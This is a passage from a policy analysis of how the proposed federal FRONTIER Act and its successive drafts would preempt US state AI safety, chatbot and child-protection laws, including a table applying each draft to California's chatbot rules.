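Its case is strongest for image generators that anyone can download, since there may be no deployer. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of links to online images that developers had used to train versions of Stable Diffusion. A person who runs such a generator at home can remove its filters. Only the developer can decide, before release, what goes into the training data.

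ARI also argues that when a hiring system treats applicants differently by race, the proof may be in training records that only the developer holds. A state that can regulate only the employer may be unable to get those records before someone sues, though a court could then order the developer to produce them.

### The sponsors' answer

Trahan's office replied that states would keep their laws on the use of AI, along with general laws on civil rights, consumer privacy, copyright and child sexual abuse material. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules, and the three-year limit would force Congress to revisit the subject.

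This answers part of the criticism. Someone who uses an AI model to make child abuse images breaks a general criminal law, and the draft would not have changed that. But TRAIGA's rule on building such a tool applies specifically to AI, so the protection for general laws doesn't cover it. The time limit also doesn't help a state that wants to respond to a new danger in the second year. Bullock thought losing future state laws mattered more than losing existing ones, because states would probably pass stricter laws from 2027 to 2029 as models became more capable.

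The sponsors also argued that the country needs one framework because AI's risks cross state lines (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). This argument is persuasive for stolen model weights or an engineered pathogen, but less so for a chatbot's effect on a particular child, which a state can address through its own consumer and child protection laws, as it does with other products sold there.

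Bullock proposed a simpler exchange, in which Congress would replace state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk with federal rules on the same subjects. He called that a "very reasonable compromise". The sponsors introduced a bill that largely adopted this approach seven weeks after releasing their draft.

### What the FRONTIER Act would take from the states

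That bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets the limits of preemption by naming three subjects instead of using the word "development." The subjects are what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, how outsiders audit or verify their handling of it, and which incidents they report to governments. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. Representative Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

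The text from the U.S. House of Representatives then lists powers that states would keep:

- to enforce general laws that don't target AI developers;
- to regulate how deployers and users use AI, as long as developers get no new duties concerning training, testing or release;
- to protect minors from harm caused by AI, including sexual content and content that promotes self-harm;
- to decide how their own governments buy and use AI.

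The condition about developers appears in the second item but not in the third, so a state could tell a developer how to train a model in order to protect children. This answers ARI's complaint about child safety, because a law on minors would remain valid even if retraining were the only way to comply.

State protections for adults are less likely to be overridden than the condition suggests. A state law on sexual deepfakes of adults usually has nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the bill would not override it and it would not need the exceptions. TRAIGA's deepfake rule would survive for the same reason. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in would also survive, because it relies on general laws.

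The word "new" in the clause could still cause trouble. It might mean duties that a state adopts after the bill becomes law, which would spare SB 53, or duties beyond those in the federal act. The sponsors' summary suggests they intended neither meaning, since they aimed the clause at existing laws that closely resemble their own bill. Judges disagree about how much weight to give a sponsor's explanation when it conflicts with the text.

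The clause also restricts mild state laws more clearly than severe ones. A state could not require a company to publish how it tests whether its models help with biological weapons, or to get a licence before release. But the clause might not block a ban on releasing any model that gives such help, because a ban is not obviously a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. A legislature that could no longer require transparency might turn to prohibitions instead.

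The FRONTIER Act would preempt much less state law than the June draft, but its preemption, unlike the draft's, has no expiry date.

Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of frontier AI, welcomed the narrower preemption and called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far (Capitol Releases). ARI also considered the bill an improvement, but objected that it would still override state safeguards and that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*).

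### One chatbot law under both clauses

California's chatbot law shows what the change in wording would mean in practice. Its duties under SB 243 and the later SB 1119 fall on operators, whether or not they trained the model. The table also lists three stricter duties that a legislature might consider next.

| Duty | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Remind minors to take breaks (SB 243) | Survives | Survives |
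| Maintain a protocol against suicide content (SB 243) | Probably survives | Survives |
| Child safety audits (SB 1119) | Unclear if auditors examine training | Survives |
| Train models to refuse sexual role play with minors (hypothetical) | Falls | Survives |
| Publish pre-release tests for self-harm advice to adults (hypothetical) | Falls | Probably survives |
| Report every failure of a self-harm filter, for users of any age (hypothetical) | Probably survives | Survives for minors; unclear for adults |

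The break reminder is easy to classify under either text, because an operator can add a timer to its app. The suicide protocol is harder under the June draft. SB 243 doesn't specify a technique, so an operator could comply with a filter, and a judge would probably treat the duty as one about offering a product. But a company could produce evidence that filters miss too much and only retraining works. If the judge agreed, that evidence would help defeat the law, even though it also showed the law was necessary.

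An explicit duty to retrain the model would clearly regulate development, so the June draft would have overridden it. The FRONTIER Act would preserve it under the exception for minors. That exception doesn't cover the duty to publish tests for adults, but this duty falls outside the three subjects because self-harm advice isn't a catastrophic risk.

On the last duty, the narrower FRONTIER Act may override more state law than the broader June draft would have. The June draft would probably have left the subject to the states, because a filter fails while people are using the product. The FRONTIER Act covers reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the failure of a safety measure, and doesn't say that the incident must involve a catastrophic risk. The heading "Frontier AI incident reporting" suggests that Congress means something narrower, but headings carry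 limited weight in court.

The result could depend on who runs the chatbot. The bill doesn't count a company that is "solely a deployer" as a developer, so California could demand these reports from a start-up that rents its model. OpenAI, which trains the model behind ChatGPT, could argue that it is a developer and owes the state no report about adults. Adding "catastrophic risk" to the incident clause would remove the problem.

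### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act (Targeted News Service). It calls for "floor preemption", which means the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. As of November 29, she had not published the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A federal floor would answer Bullock's worry about future laws, since a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. It would also make the boundary between the two kinds of law less important, because a state law could go beyond the federal rules even if a judge classified it as one about catastrophic risk.

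The new difficulty is deciding which law is more protective. Suppose the federal act gives companies 15 days to report any loss of control, as the June draft did, while a state gives them 72 hours but requires a report only if someone is hurt. The state's deadline is stricter, but its definition of a reportable incident is narrower. A judge comparing the statutes as a whole would have to decide which difference matters more. If the judge compared them one provision at a time, the result might combine the state's deadline with the federal definition, creating a rule that neither legislature wrote.

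Federal health privacy rules let states keep "more stringent" privacy laws and define that phrase for particular kinds of provision. Trahan's bill could include a similar definition, or name an official to compare state and federal requirements. Otherwise the courts would have to make that comparison case by case.

Industry groups want federal law to set a ceiling that state AI rules cannot exceed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue its chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it covers state AI laws in general, not just the handful on frontier safety.

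The complaint about a "patchwork" of conflicting state rules is weakest for frontier safety laws, because only three states have one and the three laws share most of their wording. The FRONTIER Act would make these rules uniform but leave alone most state laws on chatbots and deepfakes, which vary far more. The bill's supporters can reply that the similarity will not last, since New York and Illinois already set shorter reporting deadlines than California, and Illinois has added audits.

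### Negotiations at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so unless both chambers pass this one by early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, which should give Trahan more leverage. But Obernolte has long favoured broad preemption and supported the 2025 moratorium, and a floor would preempt much less than the bill they introduced together. The president would also have to sign any bill, and his administration has asked for a light national standard.

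The Senate has made less progress. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has been negotiating an AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two sides had not yet agreed on a bill, so the committee could take one up only after the election, in the last weeks of the current Congress.

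Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has proposed her own framework for frontier AI. In October, Londono (2026) responded for the libertarian Cato Institute, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced state rules with a single national law. A federal floor would not meet that condition, because states could still set stricter rules.

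While Congress negotiated, the companies and President Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the title doesn't limit the accord to the most advanced systems.

On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

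The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not enacted, would have reserved three subjects to the federal government. One of them is outside auditing, which the six companies have agreed to in the accord. But a voluntary commitment can't preempt state law. Any of the six that trains frontier models will still have to comply with California's frontier safety law and with New York's and Illinois's, which take effect on January 1, the day after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors.
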